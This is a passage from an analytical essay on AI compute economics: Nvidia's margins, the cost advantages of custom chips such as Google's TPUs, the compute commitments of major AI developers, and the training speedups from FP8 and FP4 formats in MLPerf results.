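Construction cost may also be the wrong total to use, since chips wear out or become obsolete long before the buildings do. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, put the useful life of a cluster of AI chips at four to five years, while data-centre leases typically run for 15 years or more. Spreading the $34 billion of equipment over five years and the other $16 billion over 15 gives a yearly cost of $7.9 billion. Electricity adds $1.3 billion at Bernstein's price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nvidia's share of the yearly total is 48 per cent, slightly more than its share of the construction cost. The calculation leaves out interest, which would raise the cost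 of the long-lived buildings by the largest proportion and so reduce Nvidia's share.

A more serious uncertainty is how much of the equipment carries Nvidia's margin. Patel and colleagues describe a markup of about four times (a 75 per cent margin) on the whole system, which includes processors, switches, network cards, memory and cables. The $22 billion that Nesov cited is for GPUs, the AI processors, so some of the other $12 billion of equipment may also be Nvidia's. The last row of the table treats all of it as Nvidia's, which must overstate the company's share, because data centres buy storage and some of their networking elsewhere.

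| Basis for the calculation | Nvidia's share | Starting margin | Gain at 50% margin | Gain at zero margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole data centre, Bernstein | 41% | 70% | 1.20× | 1.41× |
| Whole data centre, SemiAnalysis figures | 44% | 75% | 1.28× | 1.49× |
| Yearly cost, including electricity | 48% | 75% | 1.32× | 1.56× |
| Computing equipment only | 65% | 75% | 1.48× | 1.94× |
| Whole data centre, all equipment from Nvidia | 68% | 75% | 1.52× | 2.04× |

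These shares describe the GB200 generation, and later ones may differ. Bernstein thought that Nvidia's figure of $50–60 billion was for future chips, which would cost more per rack and per gigawatt. If the cost of a gigawatt rises from $35 billion to $50 billion and Nvidia receives the whole increase, its share rises from 41 to 59 per cent. A fall in its margin from 75 to 50 per cent would then multiply compute per dollar by 1.42. Buyers would gain more from the price cut only because they had been paying Nvidia more beforehand.

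### The dispute under Nesov's post

Estimates in the discussion of Nesov's essay ranged from a 25 per cent cut in the cost of a data centre to a fourfold gain in compute per dollar. They are easier to compare by working out what share of the total cost would have to go to Nvidia for each to be right, if Nvidia's margin fell from 75 per cent to zero.

| Estimate | Saving on cost | Gain in compute per dollar | Nvidia share required |
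|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's later reply | 25% | 1.33× | 33% |
| Commenter, low end | 30% | 1.43× | 40% |
| Commenter, high end | 60% | 2.5× | 80% |
| romeo | 75% | 4× | 100% |

One commenter expected Nvidia's margins to mostly disappear by 2030, cutting the cost of data centres that use its chips by 30 to 60 per cent, depending on how much of the cost is chips. The low end fits the evidence. If Nvidia receives 44 per cent of the spending, the formula gives a saving of 33 per cent when its margin vanishes and 22 per cent when its margin falls to 50 per cent. To save 60 per cent, Nvidia would have to be receiving four fifths of the spending, which is more than the share for all computing equipment in either breakdown.

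Nesov at first allowed for nearly as much. A user called romeo suggested that Nesov had overestimated the slowdown by holding profit margins fixed, when they should collapse once investment grows more slowly. Nesov replied that avoidable margins were at most about 60 per cent of the cost of a training system. Removing them would cut 2.8 years from the 22.5 that he expected the second 2,000-fold increase in compute to take.

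That ceiling came from the price of an H100 system in an Nvidia reference design. Servers cost $33,800 per chip, and Nesov allowed $10,200 for networking and $5,000 for land, buildings, power and cooling, for a total of $49,000. A deliberately extreme margin of 90 per cent on the servers would make up 62 per cent of that total, and a 75 per cent margin would make up 52 per cent. Most of the remaining difference from the later figures comes from land, buildings, power and cooling, which account for a tenth of the H100 total but about a third of the cost of the $50 billion one-gigawatt data centre. With the later cost shares, removing Nvidia's margin entirely would save 1.2 of the 22.5 years.

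romeo was also the commenter whose forecast of 1.4 times a year through 2045 includes a fourfold gain from Nvidia's falling margin. Four times is the right answer for the price of Nvidia's products at zero margin, since 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. It would apply to a data centre only if the centre contained nothing else. In fairness, romeo was estimating how much chip area a dollar buys, for which the price of the chip is what matters. Nesov's slowdown concerns the cost of whole training systems, where the same change is worth 1.49 times. Spread over two decades, that adds 2 per cent a year instead of 7, and romeo's forecast drops from 1.4 to about 1.34 times a year if its other parts hold.

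Nesov objected in *Slowdown After 2028* that Nvidia's margin is only about 25 per cent of the cost of a data centre and won't fall to zero. The same reply cites the $22 billion, but a 75 per cent margin on that is $16.5 billion, a third of the data centre's $50 billion cost. Bernstein's 29 per cent lies between the two. Nesov's figure is therefore somewhat low for the margin, but it is a reasonable guess at how much of the cost could disappear. A data centre would cost a quarter less if Nvidia's margin fell from 75 to about 42 per cent.

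### How far could the margin fall?

Nvidia could not sustain a gross margin of zero for long, because it would have nothing left to pay for research, software or sales. In the October quarter, these and other operating expenses came to $9.2 billion, and making the products cost another $29.2 billion. To cover both at the same sales volume, Nvidia would have needed revenue of $38.4 billion, a third of what it took in, which would have meant a gross margin of 24 per cent and no operating profit. By the formula, with a 44 per cent share, a fall to a 24 per cent margin would give buyers 1.42 times as much compute per dollar.

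Investors would not accept zero profit, and the break-even point could easily rise. Nvidia's operating expenses grew by 57 per cent in a year, and it has to pay for designing a new generation of chips however many it sells. If operating expenses doubled, or if Nvidia sold half as many chips, it would need a margin of 39 per cent to break even. Cutting research would protect profits for a while, but it would slow the improvement in later chips that drives the long-run trend.

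A margin of 50 per cent is easier to defend as a low-end assumption. Bernstein assumed about the same for designers of custom chips, and Patel and colleagues describe the margin of Broadcom, which co-designs Google's TPU, as high but significantly below Nvidia's. Nvidia would also still be profitable. At the October quarter's volumes, its revenue would have been $58 billion and its operating profit $20 billion, 34 per cent of sales. If customers had spent their savings on more data centres, the extra volume would have lifted the profit to about $28 billion. But Nvidia earned an operating profit of $77.5 billion that quarter, so it has a strong reason to resist a lower margin unless buyers can turn to other suppliers.

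Software is one reason many buyers stay with Nvidia. Most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and many free libraries already run efficiently on its chips. Buyers who switch to another chip must often rewrite and tune their software to get the same speed. Small customers will pay a good deal to avoid that work. The largest developers can spread the effort over hundreds of thousands of chips, so competition is likely to lower prices for them first. They are also the companies whose training runs a spending plateau would affect.

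Such discounts may never show up in Nvidia's reported margin. Patel and colleagues argue that Nvidia prefers investing in the leading AI developers to cutting prices, because a falling gross margin would alarm its shareholders. An investment on generous terms lowers the real cost of the chips a developer buys with the money, and so do the discounts buyers have won by threatening to switch to TPUs. A few of the largest customers may therefore already have received some of the 1.28-fold gain while Nvidia's margin stayed near 75 per cent.

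## How much of that saving have custom chips already delivered?

A large developer can avoid Nvidia's margin by using chips that Nvidia doesn't make. Google has designed its own tensor processing units (TPUs) for more than a decade, and it now sells them to other companies as well as renting them out. Estimates from 2025 suggest that Google gets about 1.6 times as much peak compute per dollar from TPUs as it would from Nvidia's Blackwell systems, and that an outside customer gets about 1.3 times as much. Some developers have therefore already gained part of the saving that a lower Nvidia margin would bring.

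### How a custom chip avoids the margin

The buyer of a custom chip pays its manufacturing cost plus a margin for the partner that helps design it and arranges its production. For most TPUs that partner is Broadcom, which earns its margin on the silicon, whereas Nvidia earns a margin on nearly the whole system.

Suppose a set of equipment costs $100 to make, including $60 for the AI chips. At a 75 per cent margin, Nvidia charges $400 for it. If Broadcom takes a 50 per cent margin on the chips and the buyer gets the other parts at cost, the buyer pays $120 for the chips and $40 for the rest, or $160 in total. The buyer must also pay engineers to design the chip and write its software, while Nvidia covers its own such costs out of its margin. The engineering cost is much the same for ten thousand chips as for a million, so designing a chip makes sense only for very large buyers.

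Moving to custom chips is another way to get the margin saving, so the two gains don't multiply. If Nvidia's margin fell from 75 to 50 per cent, its customers would get about 1.28 times as much compute per dollar. A developer that had moved to rented TPUs would already be getting 1.3 times as much, and Nvidia's price cut would help it only in its next negotiation with Google, so it wouldn't get the combined 1.66 times.

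### Estimates for Google's Ironwood

The most detailed cost figures come from SemiAnalysis, which sells such models to investors and publishes only some of the inputs. They concern the seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, and use total cost of ownership, which covers the server, network, building, power and finance as well as the chip. On that measure, Patel and colleagues put Google's cost per Ironwood chip about 44 per cent below the cost of a GB200. Ironwood's peak speed is about 10 per cent lower, so

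compute per dollar relative to a GB200 = 0.90 ÷ (1 − 0.44) = 1.61

Outside customers also pay Google's margin. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic rents Ironwood for $1.60 per chip-hour, up to 30 per cent less than a GB200 costs and 41 per cent less than a GB300. The last column of the table converts each gain into years of ordinary progress, using growth rates of 1.4 and 1.3 times a year.

| Ironwood compared with | Saving per chip | Peak compute per dollar | Years of progress |
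|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, at Google's own cost | 44% | 1.61× | 1.4–1.8 |
| GB200, at Anthropic's estimated rent | 30% | 1.29× | 0.7–1.0 |
| GB300, at Anthropic's estimated rent | 41% | 1.53× | 1.3–1.6 |

The GB300 row is valid only for training in 8 or 16 bits, because Ironwood has no 4-bit hardware.

Google's gain of 1.61 times seems too large for Nvidia's margin alone to explain. If 44 per cent of data-centre spending goes to Nvidia, removing its entire margin would give only 1.49 times. It is plausible that more of the equipment carries Nvidia's margin than that share implies, and also that TPUs save money in other ways. If Nvidia's margin applied to all the computing equipment, cutting it to a little under 50 per cent, near Bernstein's assumption for designers of custom chips, would produce a gain of 1.61 times. Patel and colleagues also note that TPUs connect directly to their neighbours,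 so the network needs fewer switches and ports.

Anthropic's contract with Google allows a rough check on the outside customer's saving. The two companies confirmed in October 2025 that Anthropic would use up to a million TPUs. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic is buying 400,000 Ironwood TPUs from Broadcom in finished racks for about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip, and renting another 600,000 through Google's cloud for about $42 billion. Bernstein's breakdown of a GB200 rack puts computing hardware at about $47,000 per chip and building, power and cooling at $35,000. If a TPU needs the same physical infrastructure, its total cost is $60,000, compared with $82,000 for a chip in the GB200 rack, a saving of 27 per cent. That is close to the 30 per cent estimated for renting, although the price of the finished racks may leave out some of the network that Bernstein counts.

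Patel and colleagues also give a larger figure, a cost per useful operation 52 per cent below the GB300's, which is a 2.1-fold gain. They assume that Anthropic gets 40 per cent of a TPU's peak speed in training and would get only 30 per cent of a GB300's. This difference accounts for a factor of 1.33 in the gain. That factor belongs with improvements in utilisation, and it should be counted only once if it is included in the saving on chips instead.

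### Measurements from running models

SemiAnalysis published the first third-party speed tests of Ironwood in September 2026, in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026). The tests compared Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300 by how many tokens, or pieces of text, each could process per dollar of chip time. All three chips ran Qwen3.5, an open-weight language model with 397 billion parameters, using 8-bit arithmetic.

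| Test | Ironwood's advantage over B200 | Over B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 simultaneous requests | 50% | 96% |
| 100 tokens per second for each user | 23% | 52% |
| Median response time of 20 seconds | 8% | 35% |
| 256 simultaneous requests, at Google's own cost | 77% | 130% |

The first and last rows describe the same test at two prices. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* defines internal cost as what a chip costs the company that designs and operates it, and external cost as what a third party pays to buy or rent it. Internal cost shows how cheaply Google can run its own models, while external cost matters to a customer choosing between suppliers. SemiAnalysis puts Ironwood's internal cost at $1.03 per chip-hour. The two rows imply an external cost of about $1.21 for a large lab that buys the chips. That is 17 per cent more than Google pays, but well below the $1.60 estimated for Anthropic's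 rental in 2025. Buying may therefore preserve more of the saving than renting, although estimates from different years are hard to compare.

In the test with 256 requests, Ironwood was only 5 per cent faster than either Nvidia chip. Almost all of its advantage came from its lower hourly cost, as expected if the saving is mostly margin.

Ironwood's advantage was smaller under other conditions, and sometimes it disappeared. With 256 requests, users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token on Ironwood, against 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. The B200 was cheaper than Ironwood at median response times of around 30 seconds. Nvidia also keeps its lead when a model runs in 4 bits. At moderate response times, GB300 racks that used some chips to process prompts and others to generate answers delivered about 30 per cent more per dollar than Ironwood, even with Ironwood at Google's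 internal cost. Ironwood's public software does not yet support this division of work well.

Google's engineers helped tune the software for these tests, and Google chose Qwen3.5 as the model to develop it on. The tests also measure inference (running finished models), so they are only indirect evidence about training. But they do support the claim that outside buyers can get useful work done more cheaply with lower-priced TPUs.

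### Why Epoch AI's scores are higher

Custom chips look far better in Epoch AI's data on individual chips. Compared with an H100, performance per dollar is 2.33 times as high for Nvidia's GB300, 4.38 times for Amazon's Trainium2 and 5.88 times for Google's TPU v6e, which is from the generation before Ironwood. On these figures, the TPU is 2.5 times as cost-effective as the GB300, Nvidia's best chip, even when the GB300 is credited for its 4-bit speed.

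Much of the gap between this and SemiAnalysis's estimates comes from Epoch's use of procurement prices for Google's and Amazon's chips, which exclude any markup the companies add when renting them out. Epoch acknowledges that this makes both companies' chips look cheaper than they would probably be for an outside buyer.

Epoch's prices also cover only the chip or module. By that measure, the TPU v6e has 3.34 times the GB200's performance per dollar, but in Bernstein's breakdown Nvidia's processors make up 39 per cent of the cost of a GB200 data centre. If everything else costs the same per unit of compute, a TPU v6e data centre has 1 ÷ (0.39/3.34 + 0.61), or 1.38, times the performance per dollar of a GB200 data centre.

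By the end of 2025, custom chips had raised the market's average performance per dollar only slightly. In the last quarter of that year, Trainium2 and the TPU v6e accounted for 5 per cent of the spending that Epoch tracks and 11 per cent of the compute. If their buyers had spent the same money on GB300s, average performance per dollar would have been about 6 per cent lower. The full effect of custom chips was somewhat larger, because this estimate leaves out the other TPUs, which Epoch groups with chips from AMD, Huawei and others.

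### OpenAI's 30 per cent saving

A developer can also benefit from custom chips without installing them. Patel and colleagues reported in SemiAnalysis in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30 per cent on its entire Nvidia fleet before deploying a single TPU, because it could credibly threaten to switch. The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30%* describes this as a negotiated discount, but its only source is the SemiAnalysis article, which describes a less direct saving through the investments Nvidia makes in leading labs instead of cutting prices.

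Suppose Nvidia sells a developer $30 billion of equipment and also pays $9 billion for new shares in the developer. The developer's net outlay is $21 billion, 30 per cent less than the bill, while Nvidia still reports $30 billion of revenue at its usual margin. But if other investors would have paid $9 billion for the same shares, the developer has paid full price, partly in stock. The hidden discount is the amount by which Nvidia overpaid for the shares, plus any benefit to the developer from raising so much money at once.

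The reported 30 per cent is therefore best treated as an upper limit. If it were a real cut in the cost of the whole fleet, OpenAI would get 1.43 times as much compute per dollar, more than Anthropic's estimated gain in peak compute from renting TPUs instead of GB200s. If it applied only to Nvidia's 44 per cent share of data-centre costs, OpenAI would get 1.15 times as much.

Supplier finance does not always include a discount. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards a TPU lease (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*), through notes that can convert into Anthropic shares. The 9% interest compounds instead of being paid in cash, so a dollar borrowed for five years becomes a debt of $1.54 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The loan helps Anthropic get chips sooner but doesn't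 make them cheaper.

### Who is buying custom chips

Anthropic has gone further than any other outside customer. In April 2026 it expanded its deal with Google and Broadcom, adding 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the prospectus for its stock-market listing shows total commitments of $542–567 billion. These include a five-year lease worth $125.2 billion, which Dina identifies as the TPU lease. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum amounts Anthropic owes three cloud companies whether or not it uses the capacity.

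| Commitment | Amount | Main hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year lease | $125.2 billion | TPUs |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | Probably TPUs |
| SpaceX, to 2029 | up to $120.5 billion | Nvidia chips |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | Trainium and cloud services |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | Probably Nvidia chips |

These five items add up to $522 billion. The lease and the commitments to Google and Amazon make up 68 per cent of that, so at most about two thirds of the listed money goes to custom chips. This split is rough. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, counts roughly $400 billion tied to TPUs alone, and some of the money for Google and Amazon pays for ordinary cloud services. Anthropic also agreed in July 2026 to buy up to 2 gigawatts of capacity from AMD (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026). AMD sells general-purpose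 AI processors, as Nvidia does, so the deal adds competition but doesn't remove the chip seller's margin.

OpenAI still depends mostly on Nvidia. *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* (The Information, October 2026) reports that OpenAI intends to buy TPUs, though the terms remain unknown. *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU* (财联社, 2026) adds that OpenAI planned to start using its own chip, Jalapeno, late in the year. OpenAI developed the chip with Broadcom to run models. But Nvidia's chief executive said in August that OpenAI had committed to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems by 2030, possibly rising to 16.

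The financial journalist 鲍 reported in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* that Amazon told investors its custom chips had saved customers more than $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The figure includes savings from Graviton, a general-purpose processor, and Amazon did not say how much spending the saving applied to, so we can infer little from it about the cost per unit of compute of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Revenue commitments for Graviton and Trainium had grown more than 20-fold in a year. Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside its own cloud by the end of 2027.

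Much less is known about Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA, which Epoch's sales data exclude. In late 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that Microsoft's chip programme was struggling, leaving its cloud business to rent out other companies' hardware at modest returns. They expected Meta to become a large TPU customer.

Google is making TPUs easier to get. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that Google has more than 100 significant TPU customers and now places systems in customers' own data centres. Oracle will also offer TPUs. Google says that both eighth-generation TPUs, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference, offer substantially better price-performance than earlier ones.

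### Nvidia's reply

The comparisons with Blackwell will soon be out of date, because Nvidia has started selling its next generation, Vera Rubin. Shilov reported that Rubin brought in $20 billion in the October quarter. In late 2025 SemiAnalysis warned that Rubin could wipe out the TPU's cost advantage. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis thought one version might be cheaper to use than Google's eighth-generation chips, even for Google. By September 2026 Ibarra and colleagues forecast that the TPU 8i, which has 4-bit hardware, would be competitive with Rubin.

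If Rubin does catch up through better engineering, Nvidia's customers will get more compute per dollar, but that gain will be part of the ordinary trend. The advantage of switching to TPUs would shrink even if Nvidia's margin didn't fall. So a developer planning for 2028 can't assume the 1.3-fold gain estimated for 2025 will still be available.

### What it costs to switch

Software is the main obstacle. Most AI developers work in PyTorch, a free programming framework that runs best on Nvidia's chips, while Google built its TPU software around its own tools. According to Patel and colleagues, some research teams at Meta used TPUs heavily through an earlier version of PyTorch support, but few others adopted them, and Meta cancelled its TPU contracts in 2023. Google has since been developing TorchTPU, which lets programmers treat a TPU as an ordinary PyTorch device. Even with TorchTPU, engineers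 needed hundreds of hours to tune one model, Qwen3.5, for Ironwood, according to Ibarra and colleagues.

Anthropic could switch early because it had hired people who knew the TPU from working at Google. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it trains and runs its models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips, matching each job to the most suitable hardware. The software that distributes the work took years of significant investment, according to the prospectus that Forlini describes. A company starting now would have better tools but would still need specialists. Their work costs little compared with a hundred-billion-dollar budget, but it can delay the saving by years.

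The price gap is large enough to make up for considerably less efficient software. On SemiAnalysis's figures, a customer paying $1.60 an hour for Ironwood needs only 19 per cent of its peak speed to break even with a GB300 running at 30 per cent, so it could lose more than a third of its efficiency by switching and be no worse off.

Supply is harder for a customer to control. In 2025 Google had trouble installing TPUs as fast as it wanted, mainly for lack of power, and could take up to three years to agree terms with a new data-centre company. Several specialist cloud companies have Nvidia as an investor, which gives them a reason to avoid rival chips. According to Patel and colleagues, Google got around both problems by promising to pay the rent of Fluidstack, a smaller operator, if Fluidstack could not. Buying from a competitor is also a risk, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that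 Google, Amazon and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first.

### Who still has the gain ahead

Google has already captured nearly all of that saving. It trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, so its present compute per dollar already includes the saving, and a fall in Nvidia's margin would add little. The remaining saving is Broadcom's margin, which may shrink over time now that Google has brought in MediaTek as a second design partner for one version of its eighth-generation TPU.

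Anthropic already has part of the saving from custom chips and has contracted for much of the rest. If 68 per cent of its spending buys 1.3 times as much compute as it would on Nvidia's chips, and the rest buys the same amount, Anthropic gets 1.2 times as much compute overall. Moving everything to custom chips would then add only about 8 per cent, worth 0.2 to 0.3 years of progress. Part of the 1.2-times gain has yet to arrive, because the largest blocks of TPU capacity start in 2027. Anthropic has also begun to own or lease hardware directly instead of renting it through Google's cloud, which could let it keep more of the saving.

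How much of the gain OpenAI has already had depends on what its 30 per cent saving was. If it was a full 30 per cent cut in costs, OpenAI gained at least as much as rented TPUs offer, and its plan to buy them a year later would have more to do with supply or bargaining power than with price. If most of the saving was ordinary investment, OpenAI still has much of a 1.3-fold gain ahead. SpaceX, whose AI business runs largely on Nvidia chips, also has much of that gain ahead, as do Microsoft and Meta, as far as their limited record shows. For these companies the gain is worth at most about a year of ordinary progress. Those that switch while their budgets are still growing will have used it up before a plateau begins.

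## How much faster is training in FP8 and FP4?

A developer can also get more out of the chips it already has by storing numbers in fewer bits. On Nvidia's GB200, each halving, from 16 bits to 8 and from 8 to 4, doubles the rated speed, but training speeds up by less. In MLPerf, the industry's standard test of training speed, Nvidia moved from 8 to 4 bits on the GB200 and improved its software at the same time, and training ran at most 1.4 times as fast. Some leading developers already train in 8 bits, so they can gain only from the move to 4.

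### How a number fits into 16, 8 or 4 bits

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign. Some of the others hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and the rest hold the mantissa, which picks out a point on that scale. For ordinary values,

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × (1 + mantissa ÷ 2^M)

where M is the number of mantissa bits and the bias is a constant that makes room for negative exponents. More exponent bits extend the range from the smallest to the largest number, and more mantissa bits put the available values closer together. FP8 comes in two versions that divide the bits differently. The table shows what happens to the number 5.3 in each format.

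| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Distinct values from 4 up to 8 | 5.3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 | 5.3125 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 8 | 5.5 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 4 | 5 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Apart from the sign, FP4 can hold only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To make it usable, chips store numbers in small blocks and give each block a scale factor that multiplies everything in it. In MXFP4, an industry standard, 32 numbers share an 8-bit scale, while in NVFP4, Nvidia's version, 16 numbers share one. Including its share of the scale, each number takes up 4.25 bits in MXFP4 and about 4.5 in NVFP4. MXFP8 applies the same method to 8-bit numbers.

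Shorter numbers need smaller circuits. The part of a multiplier that handles the mantissas grows roughly with the square of their length. A BF16 mantissa is 8 bits long, counting the leading 1 that the format does not store, so multiplying two of them combines 64 pairs of bits. An E4M3 multiplier combines 16 pairs and an FP4 multiplier only four. Chips don't become faster by the same factors, because the circuits that add the products also take up space and still work with longer numbers.

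The same hardware can also move twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit numbers each second, both from memory and between chips.

FP8 uses half as many bits per number as BF16, but it doesn't halve the memory needed for training, because some values stay in 32-bit form. In a common set-up, each parameter has a 32-bit master copy and two 32-bit running averages that guide its updates, which together take up 12 bytes. The working copy used for multiplication shrinks from two bytes in BF16 to one in FP8, so the total falls from 14 bytes per parameter to 13. Larger savings come from the intermediate results that the chips must keep during each step.

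### Rated speeds

The specifications published by Nvidia and Google give the following peak speeds, in thousands of trillions of operations per second and without sparsity.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Gain from BF16 to FP8 | Gain from FP8 to FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | No hardware | 2× | – |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 2× | 2× |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 2× | 3× |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 4.4× | 2× |
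| Ironwood (TPU) | 2.3 | 4.6 | No hardware | 2× | – |

Rubin's FP4 figure is for training, and Nvidia lists a higher one for running models. Google's eighth-generation TPUs add 4-bit hardware. The training version, the TPU 8t, peaks at 12.6 petaflops in FP4, between the GB200 and the GB300.

The GB300's faster FP4 and Rubin's FP8 are exceptions to the usual doubling. A developer that replaces GB300s with the same number of Rubin chips gets 3.5 times the peak speed in FP8 and 2.3 times in FP4, but only 1.6 times in BF16.

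Shorter formats are therefore becoming necessary to keep up with hardware progress, as well as adding to it, which creates a risk of double counting. In Total Processing Performance (TPP), the measure behind Epoch AI's newest trend, Rubin scores 140,000 in FP8 and 64,000 in BF16. Moving from BF16 to FP8 on Rubin gives a 4.4-fold gain, but a trend measured in TPP already includes a factor of 2.2, so only the remaining factor of two adds to the trend.

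### Why training speeds up by less

Matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a training step, runs faster in fewer bits, but much of the rest of the step does not. The slower parts include softmax, which turns scores into proportions when a language model's attention mechanism relates each word to the others; normalisation, which rescales the numbers that pass between layers; and the optimiser, which updates the parameters at the end of the step. Chips also spend time exchanging data, and developers keep some sensitive layers in more bits to protect the model's quality.

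If matrix multiplication takes up a share f of the step and becomes k times as fast, then

speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f ÷ k]

Suppose f is 80 per cent and the multiplications run twice as fast. They now take 40 per cent of the original time and everything else still takes 20, so training runs 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67, times as fast. Halving the bits again doubles the multiplication speed again but speeds up training by a further factor of only 1.5, because the multiplications now make up just two thirds of the shorter step. However fast they become, the total gain can't exceed a factor of five.

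The formula can also be used to estimate how much of a training step benefits from the higher speed. If doubling peak speed makes training 1.4 times as fast, each step takes 71 per cent of its original time. The 29 per cent saved is half the time originally spent on the work that now runs twice as fast, so that work took up only about 57 per cent of the original step.

The same reasoning can be applied to a single part of the training step, using results Nvidia reported for the small language model Llama 3.1 8B. When Nvidia moved the multiplications inside attention from BF16 to FP8, the attention code ran up to 1.3 times as fast, but training as a whole sped up by only 5 per cent. On those figures, attention took up about a fifth of the step before the change.

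As multiplication gets faster, other delays take up a larger share of training time. Large training runs divide a model's layers among groups of chips that work like stations on an assembly line, so the slowest group holds up the others. Nvidia found that imbalances between these groups became more pronounced as individual calculations sped up when it prepared DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, for MLPerf in June 2026. Evening them out saved 4 per cent of the training time. Overlapping communication with calculation improved performance by 8 per cent. Nvidia also moved attention and the model's large final layer from longer formats to MXFP8, so more of the work benefited from 8-bit hardware.

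Chips can't always fully overlap exchanging data with calculation. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026), in which companies describe their own entries, the cloud company CoreWeave trained the same model in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 chips and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. Four times as many chips made training only 2.7 times as fast. Making each chip faster can also give a less than proportional speedup, because, like adding chips, it shortens the calculation that can overlap with data exchange.

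Even the multiplications may speed up by less than the rated gain. Patel and colleagues report that Blackwell chips reached 70 to 80 per cent of their peak speed in tests designed to maximise speed, because the power supply could not sustain the clock speeds assumed in the specifications.

### The first FP4 results

MLPerf captures these limits in a single measurement, the time a system takes to train a model to a target quality (MLCommons, *MLPerf Training*). If a lower-precision format makes the model need more steps to reach the target, the measured time includes those extra steps, which a count of operations per second would miss.

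Nvidia made the first FP4 entries in November 2025, using NVFP4 for every language model in the test. It reported that GB200 systems trained the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, up to 1.4 times as fast as they had in FP8 in the previous round. The GB200 entries used nearly the same number of chips in both rounds, 2,496 and 2,560, and performance per chip rose by 42 per cent. Nvidia also reported that the GB200 systems were up to 3.2 times as fast in FP4 as systems of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, were in FP8.

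Most of the 3.2-fold gain came from the new chip. The GB300 was up to 4.2 times as fast as Hopper and 1.9 times as fast as the earlier FP8 entry on the GB200, so the GB200 in FP8 was about 2.2 times as fast as Hopper. The table compares each gain with the rise in peak speed.

| Comparison on Llama 3.1 405B | Training speed | Peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 in FP8 over Hopper in FP8 | about 2.2× | 2.5× |
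| GB200 in FP4 over GB200 in FP8 | 1.4× | 2× |
| GB300 in FP4 over GB200 in FP4 | about 1.3× | 1.5× |
| GB200 in FP4 over Hopper in FP8 | 3.2× | 5.1× |
| GB300 in FP4 over Hopper in FP8 | 4.2× | 7.6× |

Moving to a new chip while keeping the same number format sped up training by nearly as much as peak speed increased. The new chip's memory and connections to other chips had improved along with its arithmetic, so most parts of each training step became faster. Changing the format on the same chip mainly sped up the multiplications, and training gained less than half of the extra peak speed.

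Even the 1.4 is probably too high for FP4 alone. Nvidia credits it to both FP4 training methods and general software improvements, such as removing unnecessary copying of data within the chip and merging several small operations into larger ones. Without new hardware, such work raised the training speed of DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300 from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations per second per chip in three months, a factor of 1.27. Llama 3.1 405B has a simpler design, and Nvidia had been tuning it for longer, so less was probably left to improve. But if other changes made its training 10 per cent faster between the two rounds, FP4 contributed a factor of only 1.27, and if they made it 20 per cent faster, only 1.17.

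Nvidia ran the last few training steps in FP8 rather than FP4 to recover accuracy, which has a small effect in the opposite direction.

Settings unrelated to arithmetic can affect training time more than all of these differences. Hewlett Packard Enterprise cut the training time of Llama 3.1 405B on a single rack of GB300s from 475 minutes to 50 by changing the batch size (how much text the model processes between updates) and shortening the warm-up at the start. The result comes from MLPerf's open division, which allows such changes, whereas the closed division used for Nvidia's comparisons limits them.

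### The 2026 rounds

By June 2026 a second chipmaker, AMD, was training in 4 bits. It introduced an MXFP4 method for both language models it entered (AMD, 2026). Its MI355X chip trained one of them, Llama 2 70B, 3.5 times as fast as the older MI300X had in MXFP8 a year earlier. That speedup combines a new chip, a new format and a year of software work, so it is weak evidence of how much FP4 contributed.

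Many of the other entrants stayed with 8 bits, although MLPerf scores only how quickly a model reaches the target. Dell, ScitiX and the Korean association TTA described FP8 methods on Nvidia chips. The cloud company Vultr used FP8 on AMD's MI355X, which AMD itself ran in FP4. Cisco reported using FP8 on Nvidia's chips and MXFP4 on AMD's. A shorter format evidently takes some effort to adopt, even when the hardware supports it and the chipmaker has published a working method.

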